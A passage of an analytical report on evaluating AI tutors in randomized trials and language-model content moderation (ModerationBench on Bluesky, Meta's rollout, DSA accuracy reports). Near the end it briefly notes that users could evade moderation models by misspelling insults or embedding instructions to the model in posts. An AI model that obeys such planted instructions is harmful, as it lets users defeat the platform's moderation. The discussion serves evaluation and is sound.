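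Khanmigo may have contributed little of this gain. Nearly every student tried it, but the median student sent it messages on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Earlier studies of Khan Academy without the tutor had found similar gains per hour of practice. The trial can't show how much Khanmigo contributed because it had no group that used Khan Academy with Khanmigo switched off. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the organisation's founder, emphasises a different estimate, 0.14 for a full year of active participation, but that is also for the whole programme.

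The third trial took place at the University of Maryland in the autumn of 2025, before the university decided whether to offer its AI study assistant to all 40,000 students. Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant, built on GPT-4o, to their course websites (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). The courses had 2,379 students. Where instructors taught sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all the courses, the estimated effect was −0.29 standard deviations, which was not significant at the 5% level. Students with access also participated much less in online activities such as quizzes and discussions.

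In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026), the education researcher Brendan Bartanen doubts that the assistant caused this. Bartanen points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, many of them only once. If the assistant affected only its users, and 15% of students in the matched sections used it, their grades would have had to fall by about 0.37 ÷ 0.15 = 2.5 standard deviations, enough to take an average student almost to the bottom of the class. The assistant might have affected non-users indirectly, for instance if instructors relied on it and gave less help themselves. But with only 15 instructors in each group, chance differences in teaching or marking are at least as plausible. Only two instructors finished the term with the assistant set to guide students towards answers instead of supplying them, so the trial provides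 little evidence about tutoring itself.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Aged 13 and over, in grades 7 and 8 | Behind in mathematics, grades 6 to 8 | Undergraduates in many subjects |
| Who decided on use | Teachers, in set lessons | Practice was set; students chose whether to ask the tutor | Students |
| Actual use | 69% had at least 12 hours | A third of practice days for the median student | About 15% ever used it |
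| Outcome | Outside test | School district's test | Final course grade |
| Effect (standard deviations) | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 |

The trials in the table can't establish that AI tutors work when teachers build lessons around them and fail when their use is optional. That may be true, but the products, students, subjects and outcome measures changed along with the teachers' role. The first two results may also be consistent with each other, since Tennessee's estimate falls inside Sierra Leone's range. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports good results at universities too, where tools that instructors designed for their own classes improved results in supervised exams among 7,200 students.

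To isolate the context, researchers need to keep the product the same and vary how people use it, just as the scaffold experiments kept the model the same. A few smaller comparisons come closer to this:

- Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested an AI tutor with more than 6,000 middle-school students. The most promising results on a later test came when students had the tutor and also had to master each exercise before moving on, though the gains were only marginally significant.
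- Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, gave econometrics students a course assistant. Encouraging them to use it did not improve their midterm results, but guidance on how to use it improved their final exams.
- Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, compared two rules for access among 334 university students. Those who could use the tutor freely scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who first had to read the text by themselves.

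Context clearly can matter even when the tutor stays the same. The last result also shows that the direction of the effect is risky to guess, since many teachers would have expected the stricter rule to help.

### Cost, speed and results that go out of date

Paying participants in the Oxford trial cost only about £2,900, but time was the bigger problem. Data collection ended in October 2024, and the journal published the results 16 months later, after developers had replaced the models. The Tennessee trial took two school years. Khan Academy changed Khanmigo to open automatically during the second year, and redesigned the tutor again after the trial because so few students had been asking for help. The trial's finding of low use was probably correct, but it describes a version that students no longer have.

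Google and Fab AI dealt with this by keeping their trial short and letting the product change. Gemini 3.0 Pro replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro for the last three weeks, and the researchers did not try to separate the two models' effects. This makes sense for a school, which can't freeze the version it uses and needs to know what happens when teachers work with the current version of Gemini, but the result can't help someone choose between the two models.

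Comparing models with users also takes many people. If about 45% of users reach the right decision, reliably detecting a 5-point difference between two models takes roughly 1,550 responses for each. Ten models would need 15,500, and the work would have to start again with the next release. A benchmark can rank ten models overnight, and *StudentBench* (2026) is an attempt to get some of that convenience with real learners. It randomly assigns students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, to one of several AI tutors, a human tutor or no tutoring, and measures how much their scores improve. When results were pooled, the AI tutors did as well as the human ones. New models can be added under the same rules, though each still needs its own students.

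Some findings from a user trial become outdated faster than others. The share of Oxford participants who named the right condition reflects the 2024 chatbots they used, and probably doesn't predict how well people would do with today's. People's tendency to leave out symptoms, or to avoid asking a tutor for help, is likely to change more slowly than the models do. Developers who know about these habits can design for them, but they can only find out whether the design works by testing it with another group of users.

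## A moderation benchmark set against a working moderation service

Trials with users can take months. Researchers can sometimes learn about a system faster by studying what it has already done, if its owner makes that public. Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, publishes both its users' posts and its moderation decisions, so researchers can test language models on the same posts as the company's own moderation service. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared models with the service on ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 posts. On randomly chosen posts, the best model had an F1 score of 0.60, and the service had 0.22. Few other studies compare models with a live service. However, a closer look at the posts shows that the models' lead is smaller than these scores suggest.

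### How Bluesky's service works

The service attaches labels to posts. By default, the app hides posts labelled "porn" or "rude", puts a warning over those labelled "sexual" or "intolerant", and shows those labelled "nudity". Users can change the effect of each label.

When someone posts an image, Bluesky sends it to Hive, an outside company. Hive's classifiers return 128 scores between 0 and 1, each for one kind of content, such as visible bleeding. Bluesky's own software, Automod, then turns the scores into labels using fixed rules. For example, it applies "self-harm" if Hive's self-harm score is at least 0.96. The rules use only 16 of the 128 scores.

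Majumdar and colleagues count six labels as automated in this way ("porn", "sexual", "sexual-figurative", "nudity", "graphic-media" and "self-harm") and three as applied by people ("rude", "intolerant" and "threat"). *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026), an audit by an overlapping team, casts doubt on whether "sexual-figurative", which covers cartoons and other art, is automated. In 2025, the median "sexual-figurative" label arrived 10.8 days after the post, compared with 5.5 seconds for "porn" and 8.4 days for "rude". According to Bluesky's report on 2024, people mostly applied this label after users appealed against an automatic one, which explains the delay.

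### Four sets of posts

ModerationBench has four subsets of 1,000 posts, with text, images or both.

| Subset | How the researchers chose the posts | Judged unsafe | Labelled by the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | At random from all public posts, March to December 2025 | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Moderated | From posts with a label, about equally for each of the nine labels | 83.7% | 100% |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts most similar to the moderated ones | 34.6% | 0% |
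| Safe | Unlabelled posts from verified organisations, such as news media and universities | 0% | 0% |

The judgements in the third column are the reference standard. Two of the researchers used Bluesky's published definitions to judge every post, and a third settled most of their disagreements. None of them was a professional moderator, and they saw each post without its thread.

Only the random posts really test the service, because its results on the other three subsets follow from how the researchers chose the posts. Its recall is 100% on the moderated posts because all of them have labels, and zero on the near-moderated posts because none do. It has no false alarms on the safe posts because the researchers left out any post with a label.

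Even the 83.7% doesn't reflect the mix of labels on Bluesky. The moderated subset contains as many "rude" posts as "porn" posts, but "porn" accounts for about 71% of the uses of these nine labels on Bluesky. In what appears to be the same sample, Singh and colleagues agreed with the service about every "porn" post but only 51% of the "rude" ones. Weighting each label by how often the service used it in 2025 raises the service's precision to about 95%.

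### Recounting the random posts

The published figures for the service on random posts seem inconsistent at first. If it flagged 0.6% of 1,000 posts, all correctly, and 27 posts were unsafe, its recall should be 6 ÷ 27, or 0.22. But Majumdar and colleagues report a recall of 0.12 and an F1 of 0.22. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that the service flagged 0.3% of posts and that 2.4% were unsafe.

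The second pair of figures fits the scores. Every model's recall on the random posts is close to a whole number of twenty-fourths, and the published flagging rates match whole numbers of posts if the total is 988. The researchers therefore seem to have scored 988 posts, 24 of them unsafe, which gives these counts:

| | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 | 13 | 8 | 0.60 |
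| Gemma 4 | 16 | 22 | 8 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 | 15 | 19 | 9 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 20 | 46 | 4 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14 | 31 | 10 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's service | 3 | 0 | 21 | 0.22 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 10 | 104 | 14 | 0.14 |

Singh and colleagues, who appear to have used the same random posts, counted all 1,000 and found that the service caught 6 of the 27 unsafe ones. The 12 posts missing from the table must then include three that the service caught. Restoring those three raises the service's F1 to 2 × 6 ÷ (6 + 27) = 0.36. Gemini's would be 0.64 if it caught all three and 0.57 if it missed them all, assuming it made no mistakes on the other nine. Gemini still scores higher in both cases, but its score is now less than twice the service's, down from nearly three times.

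With only 24 unsafe posts, small differences between models mean little. Gemini caught 16 of those posts and the service caught 3, a gap too large to attribute to chance. But Gemini, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-5.6 are within two posts of each other on recall and differ mainly in how many acceptable posts they flagged.

### Why the service misses posts

All six posts that the service caught had automatic labels. Singh and colleagues judged that ten of the unsafe posts belonged in the automated categories, so the service caught six of those ten and none of the other 17. Bluesky leaves rudeness, intolerance and threats to moderators, who usually look only at posts that users report or that come to their attention in some other way. Most of the service's misses therefore come from Bluesky's decision not to check every post for insults and threats, whereas a language model that reads every post does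 check for them.

The misses among images have a different cause. Singh and colleagues took 336 labelled posts with a single image and found the most similar unlabelled post for each. They sent all the images to Hive and applied Bluesky's published Automod rules. The rules passed 289 of the unlabelled posts, and the researchers judged 36 of these unsafe. In 22 cases, a relevant Hive score was above 0.55 but below Automod's threshold. In the other 14, Hive gave a score of at least 0.80 only to kinds of content that Automod ignores, such as cleavage or suggestive poses.

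So Hive's classifiers had responded to something in all 36 images, but Bluesky's rules discarded the signal. A test of Hive alone might have counted many of these as successes. The rules aren't necessarily wrong, because Bluesky may have decided that a photograph of a shirtless man needs no label. Lower thresholds would also catch more harmless images, though the experiment did not measure how many. The experiment also relied on rules published in 2024 and a public version of Hive's interface, although together these reproduced 311 of the 336 original labels.

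Some errors start with the classifier. The service put "self-harm" labels on posts that used an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back to protest the erasure of the history of slavery. Better rules could not easily fix this, because Automod receives scores for the image and not the author's point. Commercial services make similar errors with text. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann et al., 2025), an audit of commercial moderation interfaces, describes how they flag both too much and too little when hate speech targets particular groups.

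### False alarms

Gemini wrongly flagged 13 of the 964 acceptable random posts, a false positive rate of 1.3%. Applying its published precision and recall to the full 1,000 posts gives 18 correct flags and 15 incorrect ones, or about 1.5%. The same model with the same instructions had a very different rate on other subsets. The counts for the moderated and near-moderated posts in this table are approximate because they come from rounded scores.

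| Subset | Acceptable posts | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | No flags |
| Random | 964 | 13 | 1.3% | 0.55 |
| Near-moderated | 654 | 75 | 11% | 0.80 |
| Moderated | 163 | 111 | 68% | 0.88 |

Precision is highest on the moderated posts, where the false positive rate is also worst. More than four-fifths of these posts are unsafe, so a model can flag nearly all of them and usually be right. The acceptable ones are unusually hard to classify, because Bluesky's classifiers or moderators had already labeled each of them. In the earlier example of 10,000 posts, precision changed with prevalence while the false positive rate stayed the same. In a real benchmark both can change, because choosing more violations often means choosing more borderline posts.

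The random posts are the best guide to what would happen on the whole network. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion posts over ten months, or about 3.7 million a day. If Gemini wrongly flagged 13 in every 988, it would produce roughly 49,000 false alarms a day, along with 60,000 correct flags. This extrapolation is rough because it rests on only 13 errors, and the number of false alarms could range from about 26,000 to 84,000 a day through chance alone.

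People could check the flags before they took effect. At one minute each, checking 109,000 flags a day would take about 1,800 hours of work daily. Singh and colleagues retrieved about 270,000 posts with "rude", "intolerant" or "threat" labels for all of 2025. Bluesky could instead apply the model's labels automatically. That might be tolerable when a label puts a warning over a photograph, but less so when it hides someone's reply in an argument.

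### How much policy the model receives

A model's score also depends on how much of the policy is in its prompt. Majumdar and colleagues tested three kinds of text: Bluesky's label definitions (242 words), its community guidelines (1,574 words) and a set of detailed rules (1,198 words). Bluesky doesn't publish its moderators' instructions, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet use Hive's documentation to write the detailed rules for images. For the rules on rudeness, intolerance and threats, they drew on phrases in Bluesky's transparency report.

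With the definitions alone, models flagged far more random posts than the human annotators did. The detailed rules roughly halved the flagging and improved F1 scores by up to 25%, partly because they listed exceptions, such as swearing at a situation instead of a person. About 95% of Gemma 4's decisions on random posts stayed the same across every version of the policy. The other 5% is about twice the share of posts that were unsafe, so changes on that scale can greatly affect precision.

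The alternative to a written policy was to show the model earlier decisions. With ten typical posts for each label, Gemini scored 0.59, almost the same as with the full policy, but labelling the benchmark cost 2.7 times as much. For GPT-5.6, the cost was 32 times as high. Most models did worse when the examples were chosen for their similarity to the post under review, and they labelled many more harmless posts "rude".

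Including examples in the prompt also triggered Google's filter, which blocked 11.4% of the moderated posts before Gemini could answer. With the written policy, Gemini refused to judge at most 0.7% of them. A moderation system has to process explicit material, and a host's filter may block the posts where moderation matters most.

### Models trained for safety

Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to detect harmful content in users' requests to chatbots and in the chatbots' answers, did worse on the random posts than Llama 4 Scout, the general model it is based on. It scored 0.14, compared with Scout's 0.44. Llama Guard also flagged 15% of the safe posts, which came from organisations such as universities and news outlets.

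The comparison is not entirely fair to Llama Guard, which used its own list of harms while Scout used Bluesky's policy. When the researchers gave Llama Guard the Bluesky policy, its score rose to 0.24, so the difference in rules explains only part of the gap. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that Llama Guard's training may have made it harder to adapt to new rules, but it is also much smaller than Scout.

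They tested a second safety model, Shieldstral, which its developer had trained to accept different policies. It found 23 of the 24 unsafe posts but flagged 34% of all random posts, for an F1 of 0.13. Mistral, the general model in that comparison, scored 0.35, but it has 24 billion parameters and Shieldstral has 3 billion, so the results don't isolate the effect of safety training. They are still a good reason for a platform to test a safety model on its own posts before buying it.

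### A prompt compared with a whole operation

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that foundation models (large general-purpose models like these) can outperform moderation systems now in use. The evidence supports this for finding unsafe posts in a random sample. But F1 weights precision and recall equally, and Bluesky may value them differently. Its high thresholds favour precision, which is a reasonable choice for a service that acts on millions of images automatically. Lowering the thresholds might improve the service's F1 without any change to Hive's classifiers.

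The reference standard may also favour the models, because both the models and the annotators judged each post in isolation, while Bluesky's moderators may have read the thread. Singh and colleagues found that 97% of the "rude" posts they examined were replies, and the annotators often noted that they needed more context. The annotators agreed with the service on 91% of posts that started a thread but only 72% of replies. If a moderator correctly labelled a reply that looks harmless by itself, the benchmark counts the moderator as wrong and a model that missed the insult as right. The football joke is the opposite case, an acceptable post that looks like a threat by itself.

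Adding the thread may help less than these examples suggest. In PluRule, a Reddit benchmark, a model reads a comment and has to name the community rule it breaks or say that it breaks none. Half of the comments break no rule, so a program that never flagged anything would score 50%. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 55.0% when it saw only the comment and 57.7% with fuller context, such as the surrounding discussion. Current models can fail to apply a community's rules even when they are given the relevant conversation.

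A moderation service also does more than label single posts. In 2025, Bluesky's service applied more than two million takedown labels to accounts. Taking down an account can prevent many bad posts, but ModerationBench gives no credit for this. The service also reversed more than 200,000 labels on posts, most of them probably automatic. The benchmark leaves out appeals, so it can't measure how many more appeals a model's false alarms would cause.

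Speed and cost look like smaller obstacles. Gemma 4 judged about 49 posts with text and an image per minute on one high-end graphics processor. At that rate, about 53 processors running continuously could handle Bluesky's average daily traffic, though busy hours would need more. Gemini cost about one cent per post with the full policy, or some $38,000 a day for the whole network. Either model would be far faster than waiting more than a week for a "rude" label. These estimates come from a fixed set of posts, however, and Majumdar and colleagues did not test the models on live traffic.

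They also did not test what happens when people adapt. Users who learn what a model flags can misspell insults or put them in images, and some may write posts containing instructions to the model. Bluesky's rules have similar weaknesses, but the random posts came from people who were responding, if at all, to Bluesky's current moderation. When users adapt, a platform can change a written policy in minutes without retraining anything, but it would still have to check that a new sentence about one label had not changed decisions about the others.

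The results so far support adding a model to the service more strongly than replacing the service with one. Gemini found 13 more unsafe posts than the service did in the scored sample, and more than half of its flags were correct. That is good enough to help moderators find unreported insults and threats, provided there are enough moderators to read the posts it flags.

### Easier posts and higher scores

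Another Bluesky study produced much higher scores. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 3,306 posts, which they judged for rudeness, intolerance or threats. On posts where Bluesky's moderators and two of the researchers agreed, the open-weight models caught 81% to 97% of violations and passed 91% to 100% of acceptable posts. Proprietary models did about as well. Because Bluesky's labels were part of the reference standard, the study can't show whether the models are better than Bluesky's moderation service.

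The posts were also easier, because the researchers used only English posts without images, left out replies and calculated these scores after removing posts on which people disagreed. Violations were far more common among these posts than on the network. For rudeness, the models passed 91% to 96% of acceptable posts. If 1% of a network's posts were rude, a model that passed 96% of the acceptable posts and caught 97% of the rude ones would have a precision of only about 20%. Scores like these are therefore compatible with the many false alarms in ModerationBench.

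Chou and colleagues used GPT-5 through Microsoft's Azure, whose content filter blocked 521 of the posts, about one in six. They counted each blocked post as a "yes", so the reported accuracy is that of GPT-5 and the filter together. In the threat test, the filter blocked 255 posts with GPT-5 and 324 with GPT-4o, so its effect differed between the two models. The Oversight Board avoided this problem in its study of political speech by turning the filters off.

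### What a single label hides

A single "unsafe" label that merges different kinds of harm can hide a model's weaknesses. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) separates three reasons for calling a text harmful: offensive wording, harmful intent, and practical instructions for doing harm. On Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 92% of the texts that carried the merged label. When asked only about harmful intent, it identified 25% of the texts that met that criterion. Its accuracy on intent was still 92%, because few comments expressed harmful intent and it correctly judged that most of the others did not.

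This matters for a platform that bans threats but allows crude language, since a model could do well on the merged label by reacting mostly to swear words. The 25% is less certain than the 92%, because people had not labelled the comments for each criterion. Instead, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rate features of each text and used a formula to turn the ratings into labels. On a different dataset, the formula's labels for intent agreed with labels derived from human judgements 75% of the time, so some of Gemini's apparent misses may be GPT-4.1's mistakes.

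Pooling different kinds of posts can mislead in a similar way. Mazzoni and Failla tested models that return a choice or a probability instead of text. They combined all four subsets of ModerationBench, replaced the images with written descriptions and removed some duplicates, which left 3,689 posts, 30% of them unsafe. The better model, Jev, had an F1 of 0.80. This isn't comparable to Gemini's 0.60, which covers only random posts. Adding up Gemini's approximate counts on all four subsets gives an F1 of about 0.89. These scores therefore give no reason to think that Jev is better, though they don't prove that Gemini is, because the two models received different inputs.

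Jev improved when it could see the five most similar posts and their labels, whereas similar examples had made most models worse in the original study. One likely reason is that the labels came from different sources. Majumdar and colleagues used Bluesky's decisions as examples, and the annotators disagreed with about one in six of Bluesky's decisions in the moderated subset. Mazzoni and Failla took their examples from the benchmark, so the same people had labelled both the examples and the test posts. A platform would need equally consistent decisions to get the same benefit.

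Jev also gives a confidence score, which a platform could use to decide which posts to send to moderators. The score was at least 80% for 72% of the pooled posts, and 94% of those decisions were correct. Whether 94% is accurate enough to act on without review depends on the mix of posts a platform receives. For example, a program that never flagged anything would be correct on about 97% of Bluesky's random posts.

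## What platforms and their staff report about moderation by language models

The models in ModerationBench judged posts that were already public, and their verdicts had no effect on anyone. In 2026, Meta began using language models to make moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram. Outside researchers can't test that system directly, so the evidence comes from the company's announcements, employees who spoke to journalists, users who lost accounts, and reports that European law requires.

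### Meta's figures

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. Companies such as Accenture supply many of its human moderators, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta reported that in early tests the new systems caught twice as much forbidden sexual solicitation as its review teams, with an error rate more than 60% lower. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. User reports of fake accounts of the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%, and views of ads with scams and other serious violations fell by 7%.

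These results measure different things. The solicitation figures compare the new systems with people, but Meta doesn't say how many posts it tested or what counted as a mistake. It also doesn't give the total number of scam attempts, so the 5,000 could be half of 10,000 daily attempts or 0.5% of a million. The last two figures are closer to a systems-based evaluation because they measure what users saw and reported, although other changes at Meta could have contributed to them.

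By June, language models at Meta had taken over about half of the review requests that would otherwise have gone to people, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta aimed to reach 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The figure of one half leaves out the many moderation decisions that Meta's older classifiers already made without a person.

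Both heise and The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* relay the newspaper's report that Meta had been using Google's Gemini and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Both also say that the models learned from human reviewers' past decisions, which according to heise included decisions on appeals. Neither makes clear whether Gemini, Muse Spark or both were trained this way.

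Meta's best-known claim about its language models is that they make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a November statement in which Meta attributed these figures to its "latest tests". But *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) notes that Meta had already given the Financial Times the same figures in June. Either later tests gave identical results or Meta was repeating old ones, in which case the figures may describe Gemini more than the model Meta was using by November.

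The 13% is also relative to an error rate that Meta hasn't published. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. A model that made 13% fewer mistakes and found 10% more violations would remove 990 posts correctly and 87 wrongly. That would be a useful improvement, but about one removal in 12 would still be wrong. The starting error rate in this example is plausible for Meta's removals as a whole, since Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta also reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted, but people posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million.

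### What employees and users describe

On 25 November 2026, the Guardian published interviews with Meta employees who described a much worse system. They said the automated tools handled nuance poorly, especially outside English, and quickly removed legitimate content. Layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two-thirds, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's story. One employee quoted by Harrison Dupré tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. In June, staff had complained to the Financial Times that the models blocked or hid harmless posts and that Meta had too few measures of the models' performance, which Meta disputed.

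These employees know about the mistakes that reach them, but may not know how common mistakes are. Some may also fear for their jobs. Meta has an interest in the outcome too. The Financial Times reported that the change could save it billions of dollars a year, though Meta denies that cost is the reason. The employees' evidence is strongest on staffing and on whether a user with a complicated case can reach a person, and Meta's comparison of models with reviewers measures neither.

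Counts of wrongful removals are harder to interpret. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. Some of the increase could be because more people know about the group, and the count doesn't show which takedowns were mistakes or whether a language model made them.

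Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a language model made a moderation mistake, even when the mistake is clear. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a New York Times investigation into users who had lost their accounts. Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, received notice in March that Meta would delete her accounts for fraud. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. When the Times asked about five banned accounts, Meta replied that its older tools had banned all of them. If so, these cases are evidence against Meta's moderation system but not against its new models.

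Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action in October. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said that its network security systems had detected a Claude tool reading profiles and posts. If that explanation is correct, the suspension had nothing to do with how well a model judges content.

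### How both accounts can be true

Average results can improve while results for some users get much worse. In this invented example, a platform makes 100,000 moderation decisions, 10,000 of them about posts in less common languages.

| | Decisions | Mistakes by reviewers | Mistakes by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common languages | 90,000 | 9,000 | 6,700 |
| Less common languages | 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
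| Total | 100,000 | 10,000 | 8,700 |

The model makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but twice as many in the less common languages. Meta could accurately report the first result while employees who work in those languages accurately describe the second. The same can happen with satire, posts about a fast-moving crisis, or any other kind of post that makes up a small share of the total. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, but coverage means only that the system can process a language. Meta has not published results by language from its comparison of models with people.

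The accuracy of the reference standard is also unknown. Meta reports in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it compares a model's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers". This is a sensible choice, but a model that learned from reviewers' decisions will probably share some of their habits. If experienced reviewers tend to misread a dialect, the test will count the model as correct when it repeats their mistake, and will count an ordinary reviewer who understands the dialect as wrong for disagreeing.

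Meta's comparison also leaves out what happens after a mistake. Suppose reviewers wrongly remove 10,000 posts a day, and appeals restore each one after a day on average. About 10,000 posts are then wrongly missing at any time. If a model replaces the reviewers and wrongly removes 8,700 posts a day, but a smaller appeals team takes three days on average to restore each one, about 26,100 are missing at any time. The system is then worse for users even though the model makes fewer mistakes than the reviewers did.

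Meta has said that people will still make the final decision on appeals against account bans. Yet more than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking it to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. The No Kings suspension lasted only 90 minutes, but it came at the height of a one-day event, so even a quick correction can come too late. During Brazil's presidential election the same month, Meta told the electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' ad accounts within two hours. Reviewing cases that quickly is easier for a few campaigns than for everyone who loses an account.

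### What appeals can show

Successful appeals don't reliably measure moderation error. In the earlier example of 10,000 posts, 55% of the platform's 356 removals were wrong, and moderators restored 50 posts after 60 appeals. That means 83% of appeals succeeded and appeals reversed 14% of removals, but neither figure is close to 55%. The first depends on who appeals, and the second leaves out wrong removals that no one appealed. Neither includes violations that stayed up.

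According to the European Commission, users in the European Union have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since the right to do so took effect, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million. The platforms' overall error rate could be well below 30%, because people are more likely to contest a decision that is clearly wrong.

Three Meta employees have worked out what appeals can establish. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, treat successful appeals as a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. Suppose a platform makes *D* removals and reverses *R* of them on appeal, and a share ε of those reversals were themselves mistakes. At least (1 − ε)*R* removals were then wrong. If the platform had promised in advance that no more than a share *b* of its removals would be wrong, it has broken the promise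 whenever

(1 − ε)*R* ÷ *D* > *b*

In one example, a platform with a 3% limit on wrongful removals makes a million removals and reverses 47,000 of them, or 4.7%. The platform could be within its limit only if more than 36.2% of the reversals were themselves mistakes. This holds even if the people who appealed were not typical, because users who didn't appeal can only add to the number of wrongful removals.

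The test can reveal a high error rate but can't rule one out. If reversals stay below 3%, the true error rate could still be 3% or 30%. A platform can also lower the figure by granting fewer appeals, without making better decisions. Hanson's rejected appeal, for example, would count in Meta's favour.

Agarwal and colleagues also require the second reviewer to apply the same rules to the same evidence. This excludes the football joke, because only the second moderator read the thread. The requirement makes sense for judging the first decision, but it leaves out mistakes made because the software didn't collect enough context. Someone evaluating the whole system would want to count those too.

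User reports provide the equivalent evidence for violations left up. If a platform correctly removes a million posts and later removes another 140,000 that it had first left up, its recall is at most 1,000,000 ÷ 1,140,000, or 87.7%. Recall could be far lower, since most violations may have gone unreported. The calculation fails if the million excludes posts that the platform removed another way, such as in a sweep of spam accounts.

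The number of removals is no better as a measure of quality. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, a Danish publication, cites an analysis by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar that found moderation on Instagram in the EU fell by 74% during 2025 after Meta changed its policies. It is hard to tell from such a fall whether the remaining decisions were more accurate.

### What European reports disclose

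The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law, requires platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is. Since July 2025, they have had to use a common template with fields for accuracy, precision and recall. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports in this format, which cover the second half of 2025. The first three columns of figures below are the platforms' own, and the last is calculated from them.

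| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Share of tested posts that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | About 1% at most |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 3–11% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 63–86% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | No possible value |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 95–98% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 75% |
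| YouTube (excluding ads) | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1% |

Violations are rare, so Facebook's software can be almost 100% accurate and still miss nearly half of them.

The last column assumes that each platform calculated all three figures on the same posts. For every 100 violations in TikTok's test, a recall of 0.938 means 6.2 misses and a precision of 0.976 means about 2.3 false alarms, for a total of 8.5 mistakes. An accuracy of 0.918 means 8.2 mistakes per 100 posts, so about 96 of every 100 posts must have been violations. Snapchat's figures can't all come from one set of posts, because its precision and recall would require an accuracy of at least about 0.89, which is higher than the accuracy it reported.

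TikTok's test posts can't have been a random sample of what people upload. Perhaps TikTok tested mainly posts that its software or users had already flagged. In that case, its recall leaves out violations that nobody noticed, and Facebook's 52% may reflect a harder test more than worse moderation. Taken literally, YouTube's recall means that its software catches about one violation in 670. YouTube probably calculated the figure differently from the other platforms, especially since it reported a recall of 0.9996 for ads. Readers can't rank the platforms from these numbers, even though the platforms report them in a common template.

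The law allows such differences because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, it doesn't define accuracy. A platform could re-examine a sample of its decisions or report the share that users did not get reversed. With the second method, a platform can raise its score by granting fewer appeals. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, who compared Instagram's DSA reports with its individual records, a risk assessment and an independent audit. Sekwenz and colleagues treated discrepancies as reasons for further inquiry, since a mismatch between two documents doesn't measure how many posts a platform misjudged. They also noted that platforms use labels such as "automation overturn rate" and "specific accuracy" for measures that aren't equivalent.

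Results by language would help to test what Meta's employees told the Guardian. Facebook and Instagram were the only platforms to report on all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave results by country instead, and Pinterest didn't break its results down by language or country. But even Meta's figures leave out major languages such as Arabic, Hindi and Turkish, because they aren't official EU languages.

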